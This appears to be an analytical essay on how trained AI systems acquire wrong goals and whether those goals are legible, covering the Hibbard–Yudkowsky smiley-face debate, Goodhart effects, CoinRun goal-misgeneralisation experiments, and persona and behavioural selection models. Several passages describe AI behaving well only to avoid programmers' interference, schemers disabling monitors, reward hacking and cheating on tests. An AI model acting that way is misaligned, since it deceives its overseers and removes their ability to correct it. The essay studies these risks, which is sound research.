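In May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that would make advanced AI safer. Hibbard suggested that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, should have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to measure that happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a euphoria drug would satisfy this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work until it was physically able to replace people with mannequins.

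Hibbard answered that this described a reflex, not intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. In that model, human happiness would mean a loving family life, food, shelter, freedom and a meaningful vocation. Babies' simple values about touch, warmth, milk and smiles develop into rich values about their mothers. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

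The comparison with babies shows that a learner's values can outgrow the signals that first shaped them. Whether they will, and in what direction, depends on the learner. An AI with a better model of the world would know more about what family life does for people, but also about how many mannequins a factory could make. If its only source of reward is whatever the trained algorithm recognises as happiness, this knowledge gives it no reason to prefer the families. Hibbard cared about many things besides the sound of his wife's voice, and those gave him reasons to leave the tape recorder alone.

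Yudkowsky (2008) replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If so, a superintelligence with that network as its goal might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. When Yudkowsky circulated a draft in June 2006, Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of contradicting himself by describing an AI that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a person.

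Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face. A trivial program could too, because the two images contain different pixels. Classifying them the way a person would is harder, because it takes a rule that the images don't contain. Suppose the training data has three smiles marked positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. One rule that fits this data accepts only human smiles, and another also accepts molecular smiley faces. The two rules agree on every training example because none of the examples is a molecular smiley face.

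Yudkowsky used an old story, which he admits may not be true, to argue that such mistakes don't come from a lack of intelligence. Researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it passed their tests but failed the Army's. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to detect the weather. It would have seemed just as stupid if the researchers had wanted a weather detector and the network had learned to find tanks. Yudkowsky thought that a planet-sized network trained on the same examples would have failed in the same way.

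Hibbard accepted that "classify" was the better word but offered a different defence. He argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, and that an intelligent learner would learn to classify things as people do if its designers rewarded it for matching people's judgments. He had proposed a similar design in 2004, in which people's agreement would train the AI to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would train its behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that the designers would then need the AI to classify agreement correctly, because it might count tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

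Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about contradiction. An AI could correctly report that nobody would call a molecular smiley face a happy person and still have a goal that counted it as one. But Hibbard had reason to complain about the example, which relies on a particular classification error. If engineers foresaw the error, they could add molecular smiley faces to the negative examples.

### When the concept is right and the optimum is still terrible

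*Magical Categories* has another version of the argument, in which the AI makes no such error. Suppose its concept of a smile covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can take a human face, fix it in a permanent smile and make copies. A reader of the essay pointed out that the smiles of a few pleased programmers would be trivial compared with what the AI could produce later. The AI's main reason to behave well early on would be to keep the programmers from interfering.

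In this version, the problem comes from the difference between a goal and its optimum. A goal ranks every possible outcome, but people usually judge it by familiar outcomes in the middle of the ranking, where a world with more smiles is also a happier one. They may know the AI's goal exactly and predict all its choices between ordinary outcomes, but never think of the one the goal ranks highest.

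Hibbard later conceded part of the point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), writing that his 2001 proposal "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". An illustration shows an AI performing brain surgery on a person so that the AI will collect its reward whether or not it helps them. Hibbard also argues that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, so an AI should learn those values statistically.

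His remedy is to change whose judgment counts. Let v(person, life) be the value that a person assigns to a life. An AI that maximises

v(the person as they will be, their future life)

can raise the score by altering the person until they are delighted with anything. Hibbard would have it maximise

v(the person as they are now, their future life)

Nothing the AI does later can change what the person values now, so brain surgery no longer raises its score. A permanent grin would score badly, because almost nobody alive today wants one. But people's values change, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to values that humanity had outgrown, so he wants the AI to relearn people's values periodically. If the AI took its future relearning into account, it would again have some reason to alter people. His design therefore makes relearning a fixed part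 of the system, not an action the AI chooses to raise its score.

### Why the items are small, and when they would not be

As with the molecular paperclips, if each mannequin counts once, the best one is the smallest that qualifies. Suppose that a mannequin of one nanogram, about the mass of a human cell, is just large enough to have a smile that counts. The matter in one 70 kg person would make

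70 kg ÷ 1 ng = (7 × 10⁴ g) ÷ (10⁻⁹ g) = 7 × 10¹³ mannequins

The same person, alive and smiling, counts as one. A quintillion mannequins (10¹⁸) would weigh a thousand tonnes, about as much as 14,000 people.

This arithmetic assumes that value is *additive*, meaning that each mannequin adds the same amount of value regardless of what else exists. People's values often aren't additive. A second copy of a novel doesn't make a library twice as good, and an AI whose goal gave enough weight to variety would see little value in a warehouse of identical mannequins.

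The arithmetic also assumes that value is *unbounded*, so that no number of smiles is ever enough. Suppose instead that N smiles are worth

N ÷ (N + 1,000,000)

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. Eight billion smiling people are then worth 0.999875, and the AI could gain at most 0.000125 by turning them all into mannequins. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it would try only if the chance of failure were below about 1 in 8,000. With a plain count, success would multiply its score by 7 × 10¹³, and it would try even if the chance of success were 1 in 10 trillion.

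Diminishing returns without a ceiling are not enough to deter the AI. If the value of N smiles were the logarithm of N to base 10, eight billion people would be worth 9.9 and the mannequins 23.7, so the AI would still take the gamble if its chance of success were above 42%. A ceiling weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because an AI that could gain even 0.000125 without risking or giving up anything would do so.

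### Extreme optimisation of an imperfect measure

The smiles are an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. This variant is called *extremal Goodhart*, in which a measure tracks what people want in familiar cases but not at the extremes.

Suppose an assistant uses a grader to choose the best of ten drafts that people wrote. Among drafts like these, the grader's score correlates with real quality, so the winner is probably good. Now suppose the assistant chooses from every possible string of 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ such strings, and almost none of them resemble anything people have rated. If the grader greatly overrates even a tiny fraction of them, the highest score will very probably go to one of its mistakes. Carlsmith reasons similarly that once a measure no longer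 correlates with real value, the highest possible score on it is no evidence that an outcome is good. The outcome's expected value is then about the same as that of one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter has almost no value.

Yudkowsky concludes that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if it lacked a single ingredient. One such ingredient is boredom, without which people would be content to repeat one experience forever. He also claims that if an AI worked from an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, mutating the specification would rapidly reduce the value of what the AI made.

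Carlsmith doubts that this holds for small differences in general. He doesn't think the extremal Goodhart argument is airtight, and he thinks its defenders need to say much more about when and why the right and wrong measures diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples of slight differences are rather specific. One of them leaves out boredom altogether, which is a drastic change.

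Carlsmith's main test is to apply the argument to people. People differ from one another, and the argument sets no minimum size for a difference that would destroy all value. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share track through the city and then end in different towns. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, Alexander jokes, one system fills the universe with rats on heroin, and the other has everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, which Carlsmith calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, and each would consider the other's ideal universe as worthless as one full of paperclips.

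One could reply that humans share bodies, genes and ways of thinking with each other, while an AI would share far less with us. Carlsmith grants this but says nobody has yet shown that these similarities are enough. He believes that a great many people, given that much power, would produce a far better outcome than a world full of paperclips. If he is right, the argument for fragility is too general as it stands, and its defenders need to say which differences would lead to disaster.

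The shape of a goal may matter more than small errors in its weights. Suppose people want both music and friendship, and a world missing either would be ruined for them. An AI divides 100 units of resources between the two, weighting music at 51 and friendship at 49. If its goal adds up 51 points for each unit spent on music and 49 for each unit spent on friendship, the best plan is to spend all 100 units on music. If the value of each instead grows with the logarithm of the resources it receives, the best plan is to spend 51 units on music and 49 on friendship, which most people would be happy with. Both goals have the same weights and fit the description "it wants music and friendship", so an investigator would also have to know how the AI trades one off against the other to foresee the ruined world.

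Some people hope that human selfishness saturates, or levels off, once people have enough, which would leave room for more generous values. Carlsmith also asks why, if that works for humans, developers couldn't make an AI's values saturate too.

He also thinks much of the danger comes from imagining an agent, human or machine, that becomes dictator of the universe and rearranges all of it to suit one utility function. We don't know what most people would do in that position, partly because laws, rivals and limited power have kept them out of it. The same limits would matter for an AI with a slightly wrong goal. For example, an assistant that can only choose among ten drafts will never find the strange strings that its grader overrates.

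## Reasons to expect recognisable stand-in goals

If training gives an AI system the wrong final goal, people may still be able to describe that goal in a few words. Engineers build rewards out of things they can name, networks tend to reuse concepts they already have, and training strengthens motives that lead to high scores. Experimenters have found small game-playing agents pursuing recognisable wrong goals, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers would have struggled to report a wrong goal they couldn't describe.

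### Rewards come from things people can name

Engineers who score a system automatically usually know what they are measuring, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a game character touches a coin. A competent system whose goal is the measured thing will score as well as possible, and one whose goal is closely tied to it will score nearly as well. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might develop the goal of passing tests, producing programs that look finished, or satisfying reviewers. A goal that nobody could describe might earn as much reward as "make the tests pass", but not more.

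*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a stand-in might be easier to learn than the intended goal. It may depend on simpler features, or it may be *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. In a game where an agent earns points by opening chests and each chest uses up a key, the agent must pick up a key for every chest it opens, so it picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests. Keys are also as easy to name as chests. The paper compares this to humans, who evolved under selection for leaving descendants but tend to care more about food or love.

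Mistakes in the reward can also shape a goal. In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the optimist, Simplicia, mentions networks that learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. They still did well as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. If ratings of an assistant work in a similar way, scattered mistakes will mostly cancel out and only consistent ones will affect its goal. People have a fair chance of noticing a consistent mistake, such as rating flattery too highly.

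But a mistake can be consistent and still be hard to describe, as the odd scoring patterns of trained graders suggest. The argument is therefore strongest where engineers wrote the scoring rule, as for a game or a set of software tests. Even there, it shows only that at least one describable goal fits the training record. Many other goals fit equally well, so something other than that record must determine which one the system learns.

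### Networks already hold human concepts

A model might learn a recognisable stand-in goal rather than an inscrutable one because the recognisable goal is simpler. Training tends to favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, and a goal is simpler for a network if it uses concepts the network already has. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has some concept of approval and of passing a test.

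Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model has 100,000 concepts, any of which training could make its goal. Picking out one concept takes about 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A goal made of a thousand weighted concepts takes 17 bits per concept and perhaps 8 per weight, or 25,000 bits. Even a mild bias toward short specifications would lead a learning procedure to the single concept. But real training doesn't write specifications. Each update slightly strengthens everything that contributed to a good answer, so a thousand faint preferences may be no harder to learn than one strong one.

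The argument also depends on the network's concepts resembling ours. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that they will, a claim he calls the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into two parts. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A car contains an enormous number of atoms, but a pedestrian at the end of the street needs to know only its position, speed and direction. The second part is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. An AI that had to predict traffic would then learn something like our concept of a car, whatever the AI's internal design.

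Simplicia cites some evidence for this from word2vec and FastText, two programs that turn words into lists of numbers. Their lists look completely different because the programs use different code and learned from different text. But describing each word by how similar its list is to those of a few shared reference words produces descriptions that look extremely similar across the two programs. Both programs seem to have found the same structure in language.

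Her other example is more mixed. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, learned methods that also worked on sums they had not seen. One network design placed the numbers on a circle and used trigonometry, much as a person might count forward around a clock face. Another also used a circle but worked from the midpoint between the two numbers. Both learned the intended function, but an investigator who knew only the first method might have misread the second network.

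A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro* separates the claim that natural concepts are useful from the claim that they are unique. If they are merely useful, an AI might have good concepts that people lack, just as rival schools of science can each have a workable theory of the same thing. The commenter accepts only that they are useful, but still hopes that a manageable search through an AI's useful concepts would find ours. Doomimir predicts that networks will have "weird squiggles" around unusual inputs, where they react to things people don't see. Simplicia replies that these reactions often come from features that help with prediction but that people don't notice. Her explanation makes the squiggles less mysterious, but it also implies that networks use some concepts we don't have.

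Wentworth, in a comment that appears to be his on *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*, puts at least 85% probability on the inputs to human values (the things people value) being natural abstractions, but is less certain that human values themselves are. That uncertainty matters a great deal for whether an AI will learn the right goal, but less for whether a wrong goal would be legible. An AI that wanted as many smiles or as much money as possible would have missed human values, but people could still describe its goal because they share those concepts with it.

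Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time-equivalent researchers work on the question.

### Training as a choice among characters

There is a more specific reason to expect familiar goals in language models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to imitate a huge range of characters, because predicting text requires predicting what people, fictional villains and fictional robots would say next. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and say the idea is not original to them.

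On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. A strict version of the view treats training as an update of probabilities:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is a careful programmer and 2% confident that it is a malicious one. Suppose also that security flaws appear in 1% of a careful programmer's answers and 50% of a malicious one's. After training on one flawed answer, the model would consider the two characters about equally likely, and after two it would be 98% confident that the Assistant is malicious. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people, which the code never mentioned. It would also explain why the effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code, since both characters would comply and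 the answer would no longer favour either.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but they draw an optimistic conclusion from the general view. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than unpredictable alien drives. Investigators could study those traits inside a model because it would represent them much as it represents the same traits in the people it has read about. In GPT‑4o, for example, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehaviour and also activated on quotations from morally questionable characters.

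The paperclip maximizer is itself an example. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning for it, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips, and they think the model was drawing on stories about AI. The answer is weak evidence about what Claude pursues, because the researchers had already written that it had a secret goal, but it shows how readily a language model takes a legible goal from the text it has read.

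Marks and colleagues describe a range of opinions about how much of a model's behaviour comes from such a character. At one end, the underlying network is a neutral engine that simulates the Assistant and wants nothing. At the other, the network is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters. If a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the mechanism might try one character after another until one held the user's attention, even if no character wanted engagement. Marks and colleagues think such a mechanism's goal would be easy to predict from the training, so it would be legible even though it didn't belong to a humanlike character.

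One experiment provides some evidence against the idea that a trained model is only a text predictor. Researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and a request to help poison a city's water, which it dislikes. The model then had to continue the user's message. It made the coin land on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across many variants, the network before its later training gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, or that the Assistant character's traits affect everything the network writes. The researchers don't claim to know which.

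The evidence from inside models may also suffer from a streetlight effect. If the concepts a network learned from human text are easier to interpret than those it developed later, researchers will mostly find the human ones. One comparison found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the later training. But a method that detects familiar concepts best would undercount such features, and even a small share of them could matter a great deal.

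Scaling up reinforcement learning may also weaken the argument. Networks that start from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go purely through reinforcement learning, with no human characters to draw on. As companies spend more on this training, language models might also acquire ways of pursuing goals that owe little to the people they have read about. A commenter on *The persona selection model* calls this an especially important question and points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which such training eventually uses more computing power than learning from text. Marks and colleagues say their impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. Goals that don't come from a character can still be legible, such as the Go network's goal of winning.

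### Motives that lead to their own selection

A third argument is based on what training rewards rather than what a network finds simple. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the *behavioral selection model* in December 2025, and a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains its reasoning more concretely. The behavioral selection model treats a network as containing *cognitive patterns*, which are pieces of computation that affect what the network does. Suppose one such pattern leads a coding model to write a program that passes its tests. The pass earns a high reward, and the training update strengthens the pattern. If this keeps happening, the pattern will still influence the coding model when the company releases it.

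To predict a released model's motives, one therefore asks which patterns act during training in ways that do the most to preserve their own influence. The follow-up gives three main answers:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence after release for its own sake, or want something that comes just before it in the chain of causes, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want influence after release because it will give them power, which they can then use for some long-term goal.
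- *Kludges* want a collection of things that happened to lead to selection in training, such as telling users what they want to hear or writing the expected test results directly into a program.

If one way of behaving earns more reward than any other, a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge will all behave that way in training. They differ in new situations. A capable reward-seeker would look for creative ways to get reward that it couldn't try in training, and a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge would keep its old habits and would be unlikely to pursue a highly unfamiliar strategy with much skill. The follow-up therefore warns against inferring a motive when current models sometimes cheat on their tests, since any of the three could cheat.

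The model's definitions make it fairly easy to sort these motives by whether people could describe them, though the model doesn't do this itself. The fitness-seeker's goal is legible, because knowing that it wants reward would let us predict much of what it does in unfamiliar situations. The schemer is only partly legible. We could predict that it will seek power, but the follow-up calls its long-term goal "almost-arbitrary", since any goal that gives it a reason to seek power will make it behave well in training. That goal could be paperclips, or something no one could put into words. Each of the kludge's ingredients may have a name, even if the full collection is too long to describe.

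Selection therefore gives us a reason to expect legible behaviour in pursuit of the goal, and a weaker reason to expect the goal itself to be legible. Since the three motives earn the same reward, we would need a further argument, perhaps from simplicity, to favour the reward-seeker over the other two.

According to the follow-up, the model also leaves out the possibility that an AI will reflect on its goals and revise them, which may turn out to be the dominant cause of AI motives. The follow-up compares this with human culture, which accounts for much of what people want but is not explained by natural selection in our ancestral environment. AI systems with better memory and more contact with each other could similarly change what they want after their release. A reward-seeker at the end of training might want something else a year later, and the selection argument does not imply that the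 new goal would be easy to describe.

### Coins, mazes and keys

The most often cited evidence comes from video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

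Both "go right" and "go to the wall" could explain the agent's behaviour, so the researchers tested them by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. This is good evidence for "go right", because it correctly predicted what the agent would do in a situation that neither the training nor the original test had included.

The network also had a second part, a *critic*, which estimates during training how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. The two parts had learned different stand-ins, and the researchers could name both.

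Langosco and colleagues found similar failures elsewhere. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In the game where keys open chests and only chests earn points, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

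The short descriptions do not fit perfectly even in these cases. The CoinRun agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin must have had some influence on its behaviour. The key-collecting agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying. Nobody would have predicted this from the description "it wants keys". The agent's actual goal may have been closer to "reach things that look like keys", or to something messier that matched this description in most levels.

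Varying the training fixed much of the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent went after it far more reliably. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept relying on location until the researchers let the cheese appear across quite a large region. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun test and also found that more varied coin positions prevented the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which an agent called ACE kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any information about reward there.

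The 2% figure is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three simple maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the stand-in led to different behaviour. In two of the games, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

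They also prove why a small share can fail. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 point on each of these, so

average loss ≤ α × 1 = α

If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, and only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent with the wrong goal can meet that threshold. The proof only requires that the stand-in lead to the right behaviour on most levels, so it applies equally to a stand-in that no one could describe.

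Their remedy doesn't depend on describing it either. They measure an agent's *regret* on each level:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

A second program then looks for high-regret levels and gives the agent more practice on them. An agent that ignores the cheese will have high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so it will get more of those levels, even if nobody has worked out what it is pursuing instead. In the cheese game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals, while standard training failed. The most flexible version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score. When the program had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, this version did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests.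 The method also needs a reliable reward on the unusual levels, which a company that trains an assistant on users' approval does not have.

Davis's characters disagree about what to learn from CoinRun. Simplicia says the failure isn't surprising, since going to the coin and going right amounted to the same thing in training. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted it beforehand, and claims that anyone who understood language models would find thousands of similar problems in them. He is right that a goal can be easy to name afterwards and still hard to predict. With the yellow gem, for example, one could list "likes yellow" and "likes lines" in advance without knowing which the agent would learn. But a list that contains the right answer is still very useful to someone testing a finished system, so what matters is how often such lists contain it.

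### The goals nobody could report

The published experiments can't show how often misaligned systems acquire recognisable stand-in goals. Shah and colleagues included a case only if they could attribute a goal to the system, which meant finding a task at which it was nearly perfect. A system that skilfully pursued something nobody recognised would have failed this requirement and looked broken. Shah and colleagues also say that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, and that such examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

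A more formal test from Langosco and colleagues has the same limitation. It assesses whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of one of a set of goals or by fixed reactions to what the agent saw. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading reliably for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random. But the set contained only goals of the form "reach this square". The researchers concede that choosing a useful set of candidate goals for a complicated environment is generally hard.

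To see how much this could distort the record, suppose that 100 agents learn wrong goals, 30 of which are easy to describe. If researchers recognise and publish 90% of those 30 and 2% of the other 70, they will report 27 goals that are easy to describe and one or two that are not, so about 95% of published cases will be easy to describe. If 90 of the 100 goals had been easy to describe, the figure would have been nearly 100%. We should therefore expect most published goals to be recognisable whether or not most wrong goals are easy to describe.

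Despite the objection, the experiments still show that training can produce legible wrong goals, and the passable wall shows that a short description can yield a correct new prediction. One of the cases from Shah and colleagues, the agent that followed another bot through the wrong spheres, came from a system that other researchers had built for a different purpose. But even that agent entered the literature because someone noticed what it was doing and could describe it.

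To avoid this bias, an experiment would have to count failures before anyone tried to name them. Shah and colleagues suggest part of the method, which is to vary the features that stayed fixed in training and measure what fraction lead to a wrong goal. Researchers should choose the training runs in advance and report all of them. They should also use a program to select which features to vary, because people would tend to list only features they already have words for.

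The researchers would next need to separate agents with strange goals from agents that had stopped working. They could train a second network on half of each agent's choices to assign a value to every outcome, then check whether assuming that the agent sought high-value outcomes predicted the other half better than a model of fixed habits did. This would extend the test from Langosco and colleagues to far more goals, including ones without names. People would also study the same choices and write a description of at most fifty words, which other people would use to predict what the agent did in new levels. If the network predicted 95% of an agent's choices and the best description only 60%, the agent would count as having a goal that people could not briefly describe. To check whether the method could detect such a goal, the researchers would also train a few agents on a deliberately complicated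 reward.

An experiment in video games would still be more likely to find legible goals. CoinRun contains a coin, some walls and a few kinds of hazard, all of which its designers named, so there are few other things an agent could learn to pursue. A language model could learn to pursue vastly more, so the experiment would have to work on language models before we could infer much from it about the assistants people use.

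## Reasons to expect goals that resist description

Some writers expect AI systems to acquire goals that nobody could have predicted from their training, and that perhaps nobody could describe afterwards. Their arguments draw on human evolution, the large number of goals that fit any training record, the way intelligent minds compress what they know, and what an AI might do once it can revise its own goals. But an unpredictable goal can still be easy to describe, and some of these arguments give less reason than they seem to for expecting goals that are hard to describe.

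### What evolution did to human tastes

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced humans who use birth control and drink sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use such examples in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that selection for one outcome produced creatures that want other things, which no observer could have predicted. They argue that training an AI will go the same way.

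Few people dispute that human desires differ from what selection favoured. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how such a difference arises in squirrels. To store nuts as a means to having descendants, a squirrel would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have had such a brain, so selection favoured a plain urge to hoard. The urge does not work very well, since squirrels seem to lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Human taste has a similar history. Genes could link pleasure to sugar on the tongue far more easily than to a concept of nutrition, and sweetness accompanied calories until people learned to separate them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave Oreos and Doritos as examples of how better technology turned a small difference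 into a big one.

It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted these tastes. *And it was surprisingly good* recounts Yudkowsky's example of aliens who know that human taste buds reward energy-rich food. He thinks they would expect us to want bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but we eat ice cream instead. The essay's author tried the bear fat and found it surprisingly good, so the aliens would have identified something people like but not what they usually choose.

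A commenter on *i ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes to prove a point*, an account of the same experiment, thinks the prediction depends on how much the aliens know. To predict chocolate ice cream, they would need to understand, among many other things, how mammals feed their young and why some plants make compounds like caffeine. With less information, they might guess gasoline. The commenter suspects that we know far less about future superintelligences than the aliens would need to know about us.

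Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to kindness in *Human Values Are Contingent*. They guess that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, and that this process came to affect their own feelings, which is why we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use this way. Cultural accidents also shaped human kindness. They credit the Christian belief that God made all people with a large part in ending most slavery, and doubt that humanity would have reached the same view in every other possible history. Their account of empathy is speculative, as they say, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that intelligent minds tend to become kind.

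But unpredictable tastes can still be easy to describe. "People like sweet, fatty and salty food" is only seven words long, and someone who knew this in 1900 could have predicted that people would buy a sweetener without calories. The description misses some details, such as why people like ice cream frozen but not melted, yet it predicts people's tastes well in situations their ancestors never encountered. Kindness also has a short name, as does the urge to flatter users, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a learned drive in AI.

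Human tastes may be a misleading test, however, because we share them. "Sweet" is a short description for anyone with a human tongue. Sugar, sucralose and some compounds of lead all taste sweet but have little else in common, and an alien chemist who had only a list of them might struggle to predict what else belonged on it. Studying the tongue would help, because it could give the chemist another short description, "whatever activates this receptor". We would be in the alien's position with an AI's tastes, and we might have nothing as convenient as a receptor to study.

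### Where training differs from evolution

The comparison also requires AI training to resemble evolution in the ways that matter. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* describes a difference that Yudkowsky and Soares think makes AI goals stranger. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, which can hold about 750 megabytes. Selection had to build a whole brain from that, so it favoured compact solutions. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors, and genes that made them real friends were simpler than genes that encoded complete instructions for faking friendship.

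Gradient descent, the method used to train a network, adjusts every parameter directly. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent has some bias toward simple solutions, but a much weaker one than evolution has, and that it can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns. If they are right, a trained network is more likely than an evolved brain to end up with so many different drives that no short description covers them. The extra storage space makes this possible but doesn't show that networks actually have that many drives.

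Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points to a difference between evolution and AI training that should make AI goals more familiar. Natural selection could not have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently, whereas language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before the training that shapes their motives. He adds that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

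Training may also be more direct than evolution. Steven Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* that evolution shaped innate drives such as hunger, and those drives then shaped what each person learned to want. He expects AI developers to write the equivalent of the innate drives themselves, which removes a step, though he thinks nobody yet knows what to write. Some critics go further and count only a person's lifetime as training. On that view, a child who loves ice cream wants exactly what her sense of taste has rewarded, so the example shows no gap between reward and goal.

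The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to selective breeding instead of evolution. A breeder has an aim, can watch how the animals behave, and can stop breeding from those that develop an unwanted trait. AI developers can similarly test a model in many situations and change its training. But a dog's options never expand much, whereas an AI might go from answering questions to having a real chance of taking control. Developers could not easily test how it would behave then, because a capable AI might recognise the test. Evolution therefore remains the better analogy for goals that only new powers would reveal, though breeding is better for goals that tests can detect.

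### Counting the goals that fit

A vast number of concepts fit any realistic set of training examples, and nearly all of them are too complicated to describe, as Yudkowsky's count of image concepts illustrates. If training were equally likely to produce any of these concepts, it would almost certainly produce an inscrutable one.

This argument wrongly assumes equal chances. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that reasoning of this kind would also show that neural networks cannot generalise, which they plainly can. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits and then sees 1,000 new images. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label those images, all consistent with the training examples. A random labelling would get about 100 right. A decent network gets well over 900, so training must strongly favour some functions over others.

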